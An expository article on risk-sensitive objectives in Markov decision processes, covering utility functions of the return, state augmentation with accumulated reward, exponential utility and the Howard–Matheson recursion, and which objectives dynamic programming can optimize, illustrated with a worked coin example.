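# Risk-sensitive objectives in Markov decision processes: general utility functions of the return and when they can be learned

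## The decision model and what it means to be sensitive to risk

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions whose results are partly random. Operations researchers use it for stock control, queues and investment. It also underlies reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The usual aim is to maximize the average total reward. Risk-sensitive objectives also depend on how widely the possible totals vary, or on how bad the worst of them are.

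### States, policies and the return

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for rewards and a table of transition probabilities. At each step the agent (the person or program making the decisions) observes the current state x, picks an action a, collects a reward r(x, a) and moves to a next state x′ with probability q(x′ | x, a). "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process got there.

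The return G is the total reward collected over one run. In many problems, the run stops after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon H. When the run has no fixed end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, which keeps the sum finite. Rewards much more than 1/(1−γ) steps away then count for little, so 1/(1−γ) serves as an approximate horizon, which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

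A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A history-dependent policy may use everything seen earlier in the run, while a Markov policy uses only the current state and the time step. In their survey *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) also single out stationary policies, which apply the same rule at every step.

For the expected return, Markov policies are enough, and a short backward calculation finds the best one. Let V_n(x) be the highest expected reward still obtainable from state x at step n, with V_H(x) = 0 once the run is over. Then

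V_n(x) = max over a of { r(x, a) + Σ q(x′ | x, a) · V_{n+1}(x′) },

where the sum runs over the next states x′. This is the Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman, who formulated the theory in the 1950s. One works from the last step to the first, and the maximizing actions form an optimal policy. The method succeeds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Reward already in hand adds the same constant to every option, so it cannot change which option is best.

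The coin example, a two-step process with no discounting, shows this. In the first step, the agent makes no decision and receives a reward of 0 or 4 depending on a fair coin flip. In the second, it chooses between "safe", which gives 2 for sure, and "gamble", which gives 0 or 5 with equal chance. The state at the second step is the same whichever way the coin fell, so a Markov policy has to make the same choice after a 0 as after a 4, while a history-dependent policy can choose differently. This difference doesn't matter for maximizing the expected return, because the gamble gives 2.5 on average and the safe option gives 2, so the agent should always gamble.

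### What the average leaves out

Policies with very different return distributions can have the same expected return. Work on objectives that account for more than this average is sometimes called *reliable reinforcement learning*. *R2L* (2025), one such paper, criticizes the expected-return criterion because it "ignores the variability of outcomes". The problem is clearest with rare losses. A loss of 1,000 in one run out of ten thousand lowers the expected return by only 0.1, so a policy that accepts this risk ranks above one that removes it but lowers the return by 0.2 in every run.

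Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare two policies, neither of which risks disaster. One reliably earns 5, and the other earns 11 with probability one half and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher mean, 5.5, but one might well prefer the first. How strong that preference should be depends partly on how many times the policy is run. Over a thousand independent runs, the average return will be close to the mean, so the expected return is a sensible guide. It is a much poorer guide for a single run, or for a series that one bad result can end early.

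"Risk" here means randomness in the process itself, which remains even when the agent knows all the probabilities that govern it. Not knowing those probabilities is a different kind of uncertainty, which more data can reduce. These objectives are defined for risk, but an agent that has to learn the process from samples also faces the other kind of uncertainty.

### Utility and the certainty equivalent

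The oldest way to express an attitude to risk is a utility function U, an increasing function that assigns a value to each possible return G. The agent then maximizes the average of U(G) instead of the average of G. If U is a straight line, both objectives rank policies the same way. If U is concave, meaning steeper at low returns than at high ones, a loss lowers utility more than a gain of the same size raises it. The agent therefore prefers a sure amount to any gamble with that amount as its mean, which economists call risk aversion. If U is convex, the agent prefers the gamble.

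Utilities have no natural unit, so it helps to translate them back into rewards. The certainty equivalent of an uncertain return X is the sure return that is exactly as good:

CE(X) = U⁻¹(E[U(X)]).

Since U is increasing, ranking policies by certainty equivalent gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate risk aversion with two lotteries. One pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, and the other pays 50 for sure. Both have a mean of 50, but most people take the sure 50. With the square root as the utility function, the certainty equivalent of the risky lottery is only (0.05 × √1000)² = 2.5.

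The most common utility function in the literature is the exponential utility, U(x) = (1 − e^(−βx))/β, where a positive β means risk aversion. Its certainty equivalent, −(1/β) · ln E[e^(−βX)], is known as the entropic risk measure and approaches the mean of X as β approaches 0. For the risky lottery, it is about 32 when β is 0.001 and about 5 when β is 0.01. How much risk aversion a given β expresses also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is ten times larger, the same β expresses a far stronger aversion.

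How risk-averse a utility function is at a given level x can be read off its curvature, through the Arrow–Pratt coefficient −U″(x)/U′(x). For the exponential utility this equals β everywhere. For the square root it is 1/(2x), so aversion fades as the total grows. The coefficient also links utility to variance. Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, give the approximation

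CE(X) ≈ E[X] − ½ · (coefficient at E[X]) · Var[X],

which reads as the mean minus a charge for spread. It holds for small risks and can fail badly for lopsided ones. The risky lottery has a variance of 47,500, so for β = 0.001 the formula gives 26, not far from the true 32. For β = 0.01 it gives −187.5, an absurd price for a lottery that cannot lose money. The gap arises because the exponential utility responds to more than the variance. As Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz (2025), in *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation*, point out, expanding the exponential as a series brings in every moment of the return, including those that measure lopsidedness and heavy tails.

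Sign conventions vary across the original papers, so they are worth checking first. Bäuerle and Rieder minimize costs, so convex functions are the risk-averse ones, and several papers on learning define the exponential utility so that a negative β means risk aversion.

In general, an attitude to risk cannot be written into the rewards so that the standard algorithms still apply. One approach is to apply U to each reward as it arrives. With the square root, rewards of 2 and 2 then add up to a utility of 2.83, while rewards of 0 and 4 add up to 2, although both runs return 4. The agent therefore prefers rewards that are even over time, which is different from avoiding risk. Skalse and Abate prove that no other way of rewriting the rewards works in general. They show that if two reward functions rank all possible infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order by their returns, and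 γ is at least 0.5, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. This rules out exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge two limits to their theorem. First, it covers every conceivable sequence, including those that a particular environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped process, where each state has only one route to it, a reward function can reproduce any transformation of the return. They set this exception aside because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting rewards would stop working in another one. Second, the theorem requires the rewards to rank all policies correctly. If the rewards only had to make one chosen deterministic, stationary policy the best, some reward function would always do so, but the designer would have to know that policy beforehand. The tree exception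 suggests a way around the theorem, since an augmented state, which records the reward collected so far, supplies the information that the ordinary state lacks.

### Three meanings of "general utility"

Papers with nearly the same words in their titles study different problems, because "general utility" has three meanings in this literature.

In the narrowest use, the objective is an expected utility E[U(G)], where U need not be exponential. Wu and Xu (2023) use this objective in *Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Process and Learning under General Utility Functions*. They allow any continuous, strictly increasing U and note that the optimal policy may then depend on the history of the run.

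In a broader sense, risk-sensitive objectives also include risk measures, which are rules that turn the whole distribution of the return into one number. No utility function can reproduce some of these measures. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish expected utilities from what they call distorted means. An expected utility transforms the returns and keeps their probabilities, while a distorted mean keeps the returns and averages them with weights that depend on their rank from worst to best. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the distorted mean that spreads all the weight evenly over the worst fraction α of the distribution.

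Putting the same gamble before two options can erase a preference based on the average of the worst outcomes, but not one based on expected utility. If options are judged by the average of their worst half, a sure 1 beats an even chance of 0 or 4, by 1 to 0. Now suppose a fair coin is tossed first. Tails gives −10 and ends the process, while heads lets the chosen option go ahead. The worst half is now the −10 in both cases, so the options tie. Under an expected utility, the −10 adds the same term, ½ · U(−10), to both sides, so the original preference remains. Despite its name, the entropic risk measure belongs with the expected utilities, because it ranks policies exactly as exponential utility does. The framework of Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz covers both expected utilities and distorted means, since it admits almost any function of the joint distribution of final state and accumulated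 reward, but an optimal policy may have to randomize.

The remaining use concerns how often the agent visits each state. In a "general-utility MDP" the objective is a function f(d) of the occupancy d, where d(s, a) = (1−γ) · Σ γ^t · P(state s and action a at step t) is the discounted share of time the agent spends on each state-action pair. A linear f gives an ordinary MDP with the coefficients as rewards. Other choices of f express goals such as exploring all states evenly or imitating a demonstrator. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) shows that for a curved f it matters whether f is applied to the occupancy of each run or to the average occupancy over many runs. For example, an agent that picks one of two rooms at random and stays there explores evenly on average, but not in any single run. *Risk-Aware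 General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) scores each run by f and applies the entropic risk measure to the resulting distribution. The motivating example is a robot that should explore three rooms but may be wrecked on the way to the third; a sufficiently risk-averse robot stays in the first two. In a larger test, on a grid with terrain where the agent can get stuck, raising β from 0.001 to 1,000 cut the worst cost over 128 runs from 0.93 to 0.48 but raised the average cost from 0.167 to 0.30.

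The rest of the discussion is about the return, evaluated by an expected utility or a risk measure. It does not cover visit frequencies, which raise separate problems.

### A short history

Ronald Howard and James Matheson opened the field in 1972 with *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, which gave procedures for maximizing the certainty equivalent under exponential utility, where risk aversion is constant. The title gave the subject its name, and for decades "risk-sensitive" almost always meant exponential utility. Stratton Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) showed that over an infinite horizon, optimal policies for this criterion exist but need not be stationary. A year later, David Kreps's *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Critera, I* allowed an arbitrary utility function on the entire sequence of states. Work on risk measures such as CVaR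 in MDPs increased around 2010, and in 2014 Bäuerle and Rieder gave a general treatment of certainty equivalents of the total cost. Nearly all of this work either assumed known transition probabilities or proved that a learning method eventually converges without bounding how long that takes. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Fei, Yang and colleagues, gave the first bounds on regret, the total value lost while learning, for exponential utility. In 2023, Wu and Xu gave bounds for general utility functions. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) studied a family of risk measures that includes both CVaR and entropic risk, and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) studied agents that learn from recorded data alone.

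## Tracking the reward collected so far

The reward an agent has already collected can change which option has the highest expected utility, though not which has the highest expected return. An agent that has collected y ranks its options by the average of U(y + X), where X is the reward still to come. If U is curved, the ranking can change as y grows.

The coin example shows this when U is the square root. The first step gave a reward of 0 or 4, and the agent now chooses between a certain reward of 2 and a gamble that gives 0 or 5.

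| Total so far | Utility of safe | Average utility of gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | ½(√0 + √5) ≈ 1.12 | Safe |
| 4 | √6 ≈ 2.45 | ½(√4 + √9) = 2.50 | Gamble |

After a reward of 0, losing the gamble leaves the agent with a total of 0, where the square root is very steep. After a 4, the total can't fall below 4, where the curve is flatter, so the gamble's higher mean outweighs its risk. The preference switches when the reward collected so far is 1.125, where both options have an expected utility of 1.77.

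Playing safe after a 0 and gambling after a 4 gives an expected utility of ½ × (1.414 + 2.5) = 1.957. An agent without memory does best by always playing safe, which gives 1.932. Always gambling gives 1.809, and choosing at random gives a value in between. Memory raises the certainty equivalent (the sure reward with the same utility) from 3.73 to 3.83.

Bäuerle and Rieder solve a betting game in which the same dependence is easier to see. A gambler plays a fixed number of rounds, wins each with probability p, and decides before each round how much of her capital to stake. If p is 0.6 and she maximizes the expected square root of her final capital, by their formula she should stake 5/13 of her capital, about 38%, in every round. She therefore stakes 3.8 when she has 10 and 385 when she has 1,000. A gambler who maximizes expected capital would stake everything in every round and very probably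 end with nothing. The gambler's capital is the running total, so the state already contains it.

### Making the total part of the state

In most processes the state does not show the total, so one has to add it. The augmented state is the pair (s, y), where s is the original state. Taking action a leads to (s′, y + r), where the next state s′ and the reward r follow the original probabilities. Number the steps from 1 to H, and let V_h(s, y) be the highest expected utility obtainable when step h begins in state s with total y. Then

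V_h(s, y) = max over a of E[V_{h+1}(s′, y + r)], with V_{H+1}(s, y) = U(y).

The ordinary Bellman equation adds the reward to the value of the next state. Here the reward is added to the running total instead, and the utility function is applied once, at the end. The calculation still runs from the last step to the first. In the coin example, the values at the second step are 1.414 for a total of 0 and 2.5 for a total of 4, and the value at the first step is their average, 1.957.

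A policy that remembers more than s and y cannot do better. Wu and Xu prove this by working backwards from the end of the run, where the utility depends on the history only through y. Suppose that from step h + 1 onwards the best achievable value depends on the history only through the current state and total. At step h, the current state and the chosen action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward, whatever happened earlier, and the new total is y + r. The expected value of each action therefore depends only on s, y and a, so the agent needs only s and y to choose the best one. Repeating the argument back to step 1 proves the result for every step.

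The proof relies on the utility being a function of a sum. For the more general utilities that Kreps allowed in *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Critera, I*, a single number may not be enough. Bäuerle and Rieder trace their method to Kreps's idea of a "summary" of the past that contains the information needed for later decisions. The sequel, *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, II*, examines when a strategy needs no memory or can use the same rule at every step. Kreps had to assume for this that preferences stay the same over time. A curved utility of the total reward violates that assumption if the state is s alone, because the agent's attitude to future rewards changes as y grows.

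Once y is in the state, the problem is an ordinary MDP. Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer (2018), in *Multivariate Utility Optimization*, point out that its reward is zero until the end and then U(y), so the standard algorithms apply. The reward at each step can also be the increase in utility, U(y + r) − U(y). These rewards add up to U(G) − U(0), which ranks policies in the same order as U(G). Because the rewards depend on y, Skalse and Abate's theorem does not rule them out. In the coin example, after a 4 the safe option gives a reward of √6 − 2 = 0.45, while the gamble gives 0 or 1, which averages 0.5.

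Laschos and colleagues consider the step-by-step version better suited to methods that learn during the run. If the only reward comes at the end, the learner gets little feedback on individual actions. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes this difficulty for CVaR, where the usual solution also adds a running total to the state. Practitioners often cope by capping the rewards or designing special training schedules.

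The method extends to utilities that depend on several totals. Laschos and colleagues give the example of an investor who splits one unit of wealth between two assets in every round. Each asset has an even chance of losing the share placed in it, and the loss is in gold for the first asset and in silver for the second. If the investor wants to minimize the average of the squared total gold loss plus the total silver loss, the best policy is to put half in each asset until the first gold loss, then everything in the silver asset.

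### Rounding the total to a grid

The drawback of augmentation is that it enlarges the state space. If every reward is 0 or 1 and there is no discounting, only h + 1 totals are possible after h steps. With discounting, the order of the rewards also matters, and there can be 2^h totals. If rewards vary continuously, so does y, and no table can list a value for each total.

Wu and Xu deal with this by rounding. Their model has finitely many states and actions, H steps, and random rewards between 0 and 1. They round each reward to the nearest point on a grid 0, w, 2w and so on, so the total also stays on the grid. The recursion then covers at most about H/w totals for each state and step. In the real process, the agent rounds its true total to the nearest grid point and takes the action computed for that point.

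Rounding is safe only if nearly equal totals have nearly equal values. Wu and Xu prove that they do under an optimal policy. If U has Lipschitz constant κ, so that its slope never exceeds κ, then V_h(s, y) has the same Lipschitz constant in y. Suppose two agents are in the same state at the same step, but one has collected d more reward. Either agent can copy the other by acting as if it had the other's total. Both then face the same probabilities and finish exactly d apart in every outcome, so their expected utilities differ by at most κd. Each agent's best policy is at least as good as copying, so the two optimal values also differ by at most κd.

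This can fail for an arbitrary policy. In Wu and Xu's counterexample, the policy takes a good action when y is rational and a bad action when y is irrational. Every rational number has irrational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so the policy's value jumps between almost identical totals, and no grid is fine enough to represent it. The policy is artificial, but the problem matters for learning because learned policies are seldom exactly optimal. Wu and Xu therefore add a bound for policies that are nearly optimal on the grid. If such a policy is within Δ of the best value everywhere on the grid, its values at two grid points differ by at most 2Δ plus κ times the distance between them.

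Optimal policies can also switch actions abruptly, as the one in the coin example does at a total of 1.125. Their value does not jump, though, because both actions are equally good at the switching point. If a grid of width 0.5 rounds a total of 1.2 down to 1, the agent plays safe when it should gamble, but loses only 0.004 in expected utility.

The switch also affects earlier decisions, though less obviously, because the optimal value rises more steeply with y just above 1.125 than just below it. If the agent holds exactly 1.125 and can flip a fair coin to win or lose 0.1 before the choice, flipping raises its expected utility from 1.7678 to 1.7701. An agent that is risk-averse about its final return can therefore prefer to take a risk partway through a run, because it can adapt its later choices to the result. Wu and Xu prove that a convex U always gives an optimal value that is convex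 in y, but the coin flip shows that a concave U does not always give a concave one.

The rounding errors add up over the run. Rounding one reward moves the total by at most w, which changes the optimal value by at most κw. At step h, H − h + 1 rewards remain, so the computed value is off by at most (H − h + 1)κw, which is Hκw at the start of the run. Using the grid's best policy in the real process can add up to the same amount of error again. Errors can build up steadily if the rounding always goes the same way. For example, with a width of 0.001, a reward of 0.0004 becomes 0 every time, and after 100 steps the recorded total is 0.04 too low.

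With H = 100 and κ = 1, keeping the error in the computed value below 0.1 requires a grid width of 0.001, and so up to 100,000 totals for each state and step. Doubling the horizon halves the permitted width and doubles the range of totals, so the grid needs four times as many points. A utility function that penalizes low totals heavily also needs a finer grid, because its steepness there makes κ large. The guarantee doesn't cover the square root, whose slope has no upper limit near 0. If the agent starts with a total of 1 instead of 0, the slope is at most 0.5 and the guarantee holds.

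An agent does not have to learn each additional state separately. The probabilities of the next state and reward do not depend on y, so a sample from one state and action can be used for every value of y. Wu and Xu use this to bound sample complexity and regret.

### Discounting and infinite horizons

With discounting, a reward r received after t steps adds γ^t · r to the total. Bäuerle and Rieder therefore add a third component to the state, the accumulated discount z. It starts at 1 and is multiplied by γ at every step, so the state (s, y, z) changes to (s′, y + zr, γz). A policy that already takes the step number as input does not need z. Over an infinite horizon, z replaces the step number.

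Two agents with the same total can need different actions if their discounts differ. Suppose an agent has a total of 1 and faces the choice from the coin example. Without discounting, the safe option is better, with an expected utility of 1.732 against 1.725 for the gamble. When z is 0.5, the safe option adds 1 and the gamble adds 0 or 2.5, so the gamble is better, with 1.435 against 1.414. Decisions late in a discounted run are close to risk-neutral because they can change the total only slightly, and a smooth utility function is almost a straight line over a short range.

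For power utilities, which include the square root, and for the logarithm, Bäuerle and Rieder show that y and z can be merged into the ratio y/z, the past total measured in units of current reward. After each reward r, the agent adds r to the ratio and divides the sum by γ. In the last example the ratio rises from 1 to 2, passing the switching point of 1.125. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* uses the same rescaling for CVaR. However, the ratio can grow without limit. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 from the first step counts as about 152 after 500 steps, so a grid of fixed size will not cover all the values the ratio can take. Among curved utility functions, only the exponential lets the agent drop y.

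An infinite horizon has no last step from which to work backwards. Instead, one looks for a function that satisfies

V(s, y, z) = max over a of E[V(s′, y + zr, γz)].

In the ordinary discounted Bellman equation, γ multiplies the next value, which guarantees a single bounded solution. This equation has no such factor, and every constant function solves it. Bäuerle and Rieder identify the right solution by bounding it. If every reward lies between positive numbers r_min and r_max, the optimal value lies between U(y + z · r_min/(1−γ)) and U(y + z · r_max/(1−γ)). When U is concave or convex, they prove that exactly one continuous solution lies between these bounds. Their proof is for costs, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz restate the result for rewards.

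The bounds can also be used to compute the solution. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation to the lower and upper bounds gives values that approach the optimum from below and above, respectively. The remaining error is at most the gap between them. If neither the rewards nor the slope of U exceeds 1, ignoring everything after the first n steps changes the value by at most γ^n/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, this drops below 0.1 after 688 steps.

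The resulting optimal policy applies the same rule to (s, y, z) at every step, so it is stationary on the augmented state, though usually not on s alone. Bäuerle and Rieder also show that policy improvement works from any starting rule. Each round computes the current rule's value and switches to the actions that are best given that value. No round makes the policy worse, and the values converge to the optimum.

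Laschos and colleagues remove the requirement that U be concave or convex, which allows S-shaped utilities that are steepest around some target. Continuity is enough because the rewards after step n can add at most γ^n · r_max/(1−γ) to the total, and a continuous U changes little over so small a range. *Risk-Sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities* (Bhabak and Saha, 2021) extends the method to processes that stay in each state for a random length of time. In these processes, the agent tracks the elapsed time, which determines the discount.

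### When the agent cannot see its rewards

An agent using an augmented policy has to know y while it acts. A Markov policy for the expected return needs rewards only during training, but *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that policies with augmented states still need reward information after deployment. Either the rewards must remain available or the agent needs a model that estimates them. For a related objective, Vamplew and colleagues had proposed computing the total from the expected reward of each transition, and a model trained for that purpose could still be used after deployment.

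For expected utility, such a model can mislead the agent when rewards are random. In the coin example, it would give a first reward of 2 whichever way the coin fell. At a total of 2, the gamble looks better than the safe option, by 2.03 to 2. The agent would therefore always gamble and achieve 1.809, less than the 1.932 it could get by ignoring the past and playing safe.

The problem is harder when rewards depend on something hidden, such as an undetected fault in a machine. To optimize the expected return, the agent only needs a probability distribution over the hidden states, updated with each observation. Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, prove that a general utility function requires the joint distribution of the hidden state and the total reward so far. Two separate distributions would not be enough, because a fault that lowered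 past rewards may also lower future ones. If the rewards depend only on what the agent can observe, the distribution over hidden states and the known total are enough.

A joint distribution over a continuous total is much harder to store than a grid of totals. Laschos and colleagues give a method that needs less storage for problems with a finite horizon and finitely many states. If U is a weighted sum of k exponential functions, the agent can replace the joint distribution with k distributions over the hidden states, one for each exponential. The agent can also use such a sum to approximate another utility function. If the two differ by at most ε over the possible totals, a policy within ε of the best for the sum is within a small multiple of ε of the best for the other function.

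## Why only exponential utility needs no memory

The square-root agent in the coin example needs to know its total because its preference between the safe option and the gamble changes as the total grows. With exponential utility, the preference is the same at every total because e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b.

For a risk-averse agent, with β above 0, maximizing the average of (1 − e^(−βG))/β means minimizing the average of e^(−βG). If the agent has collected y and X is still to come, then

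E[e^(−β(y + X))] = e^(−βy) · E[e^(−βX)].

The factor e^(−βy) is the same for every action, so it does not affect which action is best. The table gives the average of e^(−βG) in the coin example for β = 0.3; lower is better.

| Total so far | Safe | Gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.549 | 0.612 | Safe |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.184 | Safe |

Going from a total of 0 to a total of 4 multiplies both entries by e^(−1.2), about 0.301, which doesn't change their order. A less risk-averse agent with β = 0.1 gambles in both cases, because the gamble's certainty equivalent is 2.19, more than the safe option's 2. The options tie when e^(−2β) = ½(1 + e^(−5β)), at β ≈ 0.164. The best policy for the square root is to play safe after a 0 and gamble after a 4, and no value of β produces that policy.

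### The Howard–Matheson recursion

Since the total drops out, the backward calculation can use the original states. Let W_h(s) be the smallest average of e^(−βX) obtainable from state s at step h, where X is the reward from that step on. Then

W_h(s) = min over a of e^(−βr(s, a)) · Σ q(s′ | s, a) · W_{h+1}(s′), with W_{H+1}(s) = 1.

Taking logarithms turns this into a recursion for the certainty equivalent V_h(s) = −(1/β) · ln W_h(s):

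V_h(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (1/β) · ln Σ q(s′ | s, a) · e^(−βV_{h+1}(s′)) }, with V_{H+1}(s) = 0.

Howard and Matheson introduced this method in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. It changes the ordinary Bellman equation only by replacing the mean of the next values with their certainty equivalent. A random reward goes inside the average together with the next value. In the coin example with β = 0.3, the second step is worth 2 and the first toss is worth 1.43, so the whole run is worth 3.43. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* point out that the resulting policy is optimal even among policies that use the full history.

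For a fixed policy, each step backward in time multiplies W by the same matrix, whose entries are q(s′ | s) · e^(−βr(s)). Howard and Matheson used this property for undiscounted processes that never end. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, the certainty equivalent grows by −(1/β) · ln λ per step in the long run.

### Which other objectives work this way

Marthe and colleagues asked which other objectives can be optimized step by step on the original states when the horizon is finite and there is no discounting. They considered an idealized procedure that works backward from the last step, keeping the whole distribution of the remaining return for every state and action. In each state, it picks the action whose distribution scores best under the objective and uses that distribution in the calculation for earlier steps. They call an objective *Bellman optimizable* if this procedure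 finds the best policy in every MDP. They proved that the only continuous objectives of this kind are the expected return, exponential utility, and any objective that ranks distributions in the same order as one of these.

The proof uses two small processes to derive two properties that the objective must have. In the first process, the agent has probability p of reaching a choice between return distributions A and B, and otherwise receives distribution C. The procedure compares A with B without considering p or C. For its choice to also be right when judged from the start of the run, the objective must have the **independence property**: if A is at least as good as B, then getting A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as getting B with probability p and C otherwise.

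CVaR lacks this property. In the earlier choice between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 4, the sure 1 on its own has the higher average over the worst half of outcomes. Suppose tails on the preceding coin toss now pays 10 instead of −10. The worst half of the runs are then those with heads, which average 1 under the sure option and 2 under the gamble. The gamble is now better, but the procedure still picks the sure 1.

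Independence is the central axiom in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They proved that any continuous objective that satisfies it ranks distributions by the average of some utility function U, so only expected utilities remain as candidates.

In the second process, the first step gives a fixed reward c, and the agent then chooses between A and B. The procedure makes that choice without using c, so the objective must have the **translation property**: if A is at least as good as B, it remains so after c is added to every outcome of both. The square root lacks this property, since adding 4 reverses the preference in the coin example.

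A short calculation shows which utility functions pass. Let φ(h) be the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 0 or h. By the translation property, the two remain equally good after adding any x to both, so

½U(x) + ½U(x + h) = U(x + φ(h)) for every x.

Differentiating once with respect to h and setting h = 0 gives φ′(0) = ½. Differentiating again gives U″(x) = 4φ″(0) · U′(x). The Arrow–Pratt coefficient −U″/U′ is therefore the same at every x. If it is zero, U is a straight line; otherwise, U is an exponential. The calculation assumes that U is smooth, which Marthe and colleagues justify by an approximation argument.

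Howard and Matheson had arrived at the same functions from an assumption about the decision maker's preferences. According to *Paper Note: Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024), an online summary of their article, they assumed a "delta property", which means that raising every prize in a lottery by the same amount raises its certainty equivalent by that amount. The theorem shows that the algorithm requires this property whether or not it describes anyone's preferences. A person who would take more risk after a gain than after a loss has a reason to reject exponential utility, even though it is convenient.

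The continuity condition requires that a small change in the distribution, measured by 1-Wasserstein distance, changes the objective only slightly. This distance is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Value at risk, which is a quantile, is not continuous in this sense. If a return is 0 with probability 0.501 and 5 otherwise, its median is 0, but shifting 0.2% of the probability from 0 to 5 makes the median 5. The theorem does not cover discontinuous objectives, but both properties are still necessary for them, and quantiles fail independence.

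The worst possible return shows that the continuity condition matters. This objective is discontinuous, because a disaster with a probability of one in a billion determines it. Yet the backward calculation finds the policy with the best worst case, since the worst return from a state is the lowest possible sum of the reward and the worst return from the next state. The objective is the limit of the entropic risk measure as β grows without bound.

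The theorem also requires that a utility function work without extra memory in every MDP. Other utility functions can work without it in particular problems, such as the betting game, where the state already contains the gambler's capital.

### What tracking whole distributions adds

The procedure in the theorem already has the full distribution of future returns, so better information about the future cannot enlarge the class. It lacks information about the reward collected so far and about what happens on other branches of the process. Methods that learn return distributions with neural networks can still perform well, which Marthe and colleagues attribute to benefits such as more stable training.

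Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) agree in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* that tracking distributions on the original states solves only problems that classic dynamic programming can also solve. When the state also includes a record of past rewards, which they call "stock", tracking distributions can optimize some objectives that classic dynamic programming cannot, even with the same record.

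Exponential utility can also help with objectives outside the class. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) compute the optimal policies for all values of β and use them to approximate the best policy for CVaR or for the probability of crossing a threshold. They report tight approximations, and the user does not have to choose β, which is hard to interpret. In the coin example, however, the search finds only two policies, always gambling for β below 0.164 and always playing safe above it, so it misses the policy with memory that is best for the square root.

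### Evaluating a fixed policy

Many more quantities can be computed step by step when the policy is already fixed. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, define a set of statistics as *Bellman closed* if their values at one state follow from the reward and the values of the same statistics at the next states, by a rule that works in any MDP. The mean is closed on its own. The average square is not, because

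E[(r + X)²] = r² + 2r · E[X] + E[X²],

which also requires the mean. The mean and the average square together are closed, and so are the first K moments for any K.

The same formula shows why this does not carry over to optimization. The weight on the mean, 2r, depends on an earlier reward. For a fixed policy, one can compute both moments first and combine them later, but an agent choosing an action needs the weight when it chooses. Suppose the safe option in the coin example pays 3 instead of 2, and the agent maximizes the average square of its return. The gamble is better after a reward of 0, with an average square of 12.5 against 9, but the safe option is better after a reward of 4, with 49 against 48.5.

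Rowland and colleagues also determine which finite sets of statistics are closed when each statistic is the average of some function of the return. Adding a reward shifts the argument of each function, so a set is closed only if the shifted functions are combinations of the original ones. This leaves only combinations of x^ℓ · e^(λx), where ℓ is a whole number. Without discounting, one can therefore compute the moments, or the averages of e^(−βX), X · e^(−βX) and so on. Marthe and colleagues give the recursion. Discounting also rescales the argument, which rules out the exponentials and leaves only the moments.

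Quantiles are not closed. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to one state with a median return of 0 and another with a median of 10. If the first returns 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 otherwise, and the second always returns 10, the overall median is 10. If the first always returns 0, and the second returns 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the overall median is 0. So the two medians don't determine the overall median. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves that adding a finite set of statistics cannot make quantiles closed, while the minimum and maximum can be closed.

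Approximate evaluation is still possible for statistics outside these sets. Marthe and colleagues represent each return distribution by N equally weighted points. If each reward varies over a range of Δ, the Wasserstein distance between the approximate and true distributions is at most H²Δ/(2N), where H is the number of steps. In their test on a 70-step chain with rewards of 0 or 1 and N = 1,000, this bound was 2.45 for a return between 0 and 70, and the actual error was about half that. The bound for CVaR is 1/α times as large, so it is ten times as large for the worst 10% of outcomes.

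### Discounting makes the policy depend on time

With discounting, the return is r + γX, where X is the return from the next step on, and

e^(−β(r + γX)) = e^(−βr) · e^(−(βγ)X).

The collected reward still drops out, but the agent's risk aversion toward X is βγ instead of β. After t steps it is βγ^t. If V(s; β) is the best certainty equivalent from state s with risk aversion β, the recursion becomes

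V(s; β) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (1/β) · ln Σ q(s′ | s, a) · e^(−βγV(s′; βγ)) }.

The value for one β depends on the value for βγ, which depends on the value for βγ², and so on without end. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026) credits Chung and Sobel (1987) with showing that Markov policies are still enough, though the best one may have to change over time. Bhabak and Saha find the same pattern when the process stays in each state for a random length of time. The optimal policy depends on the elapsed time but not on the accumulated cost.

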